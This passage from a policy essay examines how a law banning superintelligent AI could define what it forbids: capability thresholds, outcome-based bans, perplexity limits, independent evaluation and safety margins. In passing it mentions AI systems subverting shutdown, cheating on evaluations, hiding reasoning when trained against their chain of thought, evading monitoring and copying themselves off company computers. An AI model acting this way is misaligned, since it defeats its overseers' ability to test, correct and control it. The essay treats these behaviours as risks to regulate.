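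- ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a system superior to humans "in most domains", or one capable of threatening or displacing the federal government.

These differences would matter in court. A system that is as good as people at law, medicine and programming but poor at everything else might match them across "a broad range" of domains without surpassing them in "most".

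The official summary's wording may already cover models on sale. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced that all paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days. One set of games is not a broad range of tasks, but a prosecutor could add results from mathematics, programming and other fields. The case would then depend on which humans the court used for comparison. ARC Prize used ordinary members of the public. If the comparison is with the average person, the law may forbid existing products. If it is with the best person in each field, a company could comply by leaving its system worse than the best humans at a few harmless tasks, such as writing sonnets.

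The clause about easy modification is an improvement because it deals with the problem of the two harnesses. Changing the software around a model to raise its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent counts as an easy modification. But "easily" is still vague, and a developer can't foresee every modification that someone will invent.

MeriTalk also reports that the bill would prohibit dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. An engineer can test for this ability by trying to shut the system down. But even simple malware can resist shutdown, so the drafters would have to say what else makes the ability dangerous.

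A developer cannot use any of these definitions to determine before training whether the result will be legal. For that, the bill relies on a different rule, which would pause the development of systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems. This resembles Hart's solution for fair rates, in which an agency supplies the detail. But the permanent ban would remain, and a company that followed the department's rules could still train a superintelligence by accident. Whether its staff would then be guilty should depend on what the law required them to know.

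### Bans defined by their outcome

The part of the bill about destroying or disempowering humanity defines the forbidden system by the disaster it could cause. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticised this approach. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as general as a person's. The corporate lawyer who wrote the post had seen campaigners define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction.

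The lawyer's main objection was that such a ban comes too late. If only extinction can show that a system was forbidden, nobody will be left to enforce the law. The post adds that ordinary law can tolerate unclear terms because society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but it might not survive one mistake about AGI. It also predicts that companies would study the unclear parts of the definition to stay technically compliant, as multinationals do with tax law, and would treat any fines as a business expense.

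A ban on systems that *could* cause extinction applies before anybody dies, just as the American pathogen policy applies before an outbreak, so the objection about timing is hasty. The real difficulty is proof. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a system could destroy humanity, and nobody can test that by experiment. Experts already disagree about the danger, and they would still disagree when testifying.

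The prediction of evasion is more convincing, and the lawyer proposed banning precursors to prevent it. Arms control uses exact quantities of this kind, including 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile payload of 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres. The post suggests autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception as illustrative AI equivalents.

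These examples match the nuclear ones poorly. "Scalable" and "systematic" are matters of degree, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium. The quantities of plutonium and uranium also measure what a weapon-maker needs, so their closest equivalent in AI is a limit on chips or compute. The lawyer distrusted compute caps as a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around. The analogy therefore supports the method the post criticises more than the one it recommends.

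One commenter doubted that campaigners usually define AGI by outcome, since most proposals the commenter had heard of limited training compute or the ownership of chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Another commenter argued for starting with a definition that everybody knows is too wide and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because the time for action may run out before anyone finds an accurate one. This approach deliberately accepts one half of the dilemma to avoid the other, which is reasonable if the danger is as great as the commenter believed.

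A third commenter compared a ban on superintelligence to the American ban on assault weapons. Congress listed particular models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds, but more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and the commenter thought the law did little to reduce gun violence. The commenter concluded that a longer list of technical rules would not stop superintelligence either. In the commenter's view, the leaders of the United States and China would have to fear superintelligence enough to ban a list of activities, along with any new method the list missed, and to use force if necessary to uphold the ban.

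The lawyer answered that companies would still hand their lawyers a written text and tell them to find a way around it. Both were partly right. Governments determined to enforce a rule can deal with evasion, as American prosecutors did under the Analogue Act. But two governments that have agreed only on a feeling may discover, in the first doubtful case, that they meant different things.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

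In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that might avoid some of these problems. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal built on an essay from eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

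The suggested measure is *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *T* tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i.$$

Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, where lower numbers mean better predictions. If he used natural logarithms, a model in that range is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

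Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so a company could stop before it crossed a limit, which a test of finished abilities would not allow. But per-token figures from different companies are not comparable, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its figure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log-probabilities of the tokens add up to 910 for each. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. The second company then appears to be far over a limit that the first has only just reached.

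Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

A more serious problem is that perplexity, like compute, is a proxy for capability. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be. A model can also gain abilities from later training or a better harness while its ability to predict ordinary text barely changes. The proposal therefore gains clarity but tracks capability imperfectly. It may still track capability more closely than compute thresholds do, because it accounts for better training methods.

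Altman and Brockman gave no number for the limit and acknowledged that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". They wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model does. In Evans's terms, this threshold is a speed bump, because it delays developers only until their monitoring is good enough.

### How the definitions compare

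The table treats each definition as if it were a ban.

| What the ban forbids | Acceptable work it might forbid | Dangerous work it might allow | Can a developer apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the most advanced models | Competing with a product already on sale | Using a dangerous model that others have overtaken | Only by forecasting |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Finding flaws so that defenders can fix them | Building a model that excels at designing poisons | Only by forecasting |
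| Outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Very little | Building a system with a few deliberate weaknesses | Only by forecasting |
| Matching humans across a broad range of tasks | Selling some existing models | Building a system that is dangerous in one narrow field | Only by forecasting |
| Being able to destroy or disempower humanity | Very little, if courts demand proof | Almost anything, since proof is so difficult | Hardly at all |
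| A log-perplexity below a stated number | Building a harmless model that predicts text well | Making a model dangerous through later training or software | Partly, and it can be checked during training |

The definitions closest to what people fear are the hardest to prove, and the easiest one to measure is the least informative about danger. A law could combine two of them, for example by using perplexity to decide when a developer must stop and test for particular abilities. The developer would then know when to stop, but not whether it would be allowed to continue after the tests.

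### Repairs to a capability ban

A ban could instead forbid a model unless its developer can rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" suggests. OpenAI acted on the possibility alone when it introduced controls 25 days before it concluded that Astra was Critical.

This would give the developer a reason to test well. A company that has to rule out a horizon above 40 hours benefits from good tests, whereas a wide interval protects it if a prosecutor has to prove that the model exceeds that limit. But existing tests are often too weak to rule this out. When METR left out the cheating, its interval for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A strict rule would forbid almost any advanced model on evidence like that. "Rule out" is also vague, because nobody can rule out anything with certainty, and the law would have to state how small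 a chance is small enough.

Independent evaluators could also help, since they have less reason than the developer to read "many" or "novel" generously. But current arrangements are far from independent, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

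A law could give evaluators a right to publish and fuller access to companies' systems. METR thought that ordinary testing before release could never establish whether a model had merely learned to evade monitoring. But independence would not solve the problem of measurement, since METR had no stake in the answer and still got three results.

A legislature could also leave a safety margin. Suppose that models become dangerous at a horizon of *D* hours, that the true horizon may be *e* times the measured one, and that a model's horizon may grow by a factor of *g* between one test and the next. The legal limit should then be no higher than

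$$L = \frac{D}{e\,g}.$$

With METR's usual scoring, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If *D* is 40 hours and the horizon could grow by 40 per cent between tests, the limit is about 8 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it under all three ways of scoring. If the margin also had to cover the doubt about cheating, *e* would be at least 24 and the limit would fall below an hour and a quarter. Margins strengthen a weak ban by forbidding more work that is acceptable, and how much more depends mostly on how good the tests are.

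The remaining option is to forbid particular activities that make dangerous systems more likely. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it. A ban on such training would be categorical, and a developer could follow it from the first day while an inspector could check compliance against training records. A law could also forbid running an advanced model without monitoring, or letting it copy itself to computers outside the company.

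Such rules avoid most of the trouble with measurement, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. In December 2026, after American agencies and technology companies had urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". A company might obey every rule and still produce a dangerous system by ordinary training. A drafter could guard against this by adding "or any activity that creates a similar risk", but officials would then have to decide how similar a risk must be to count.
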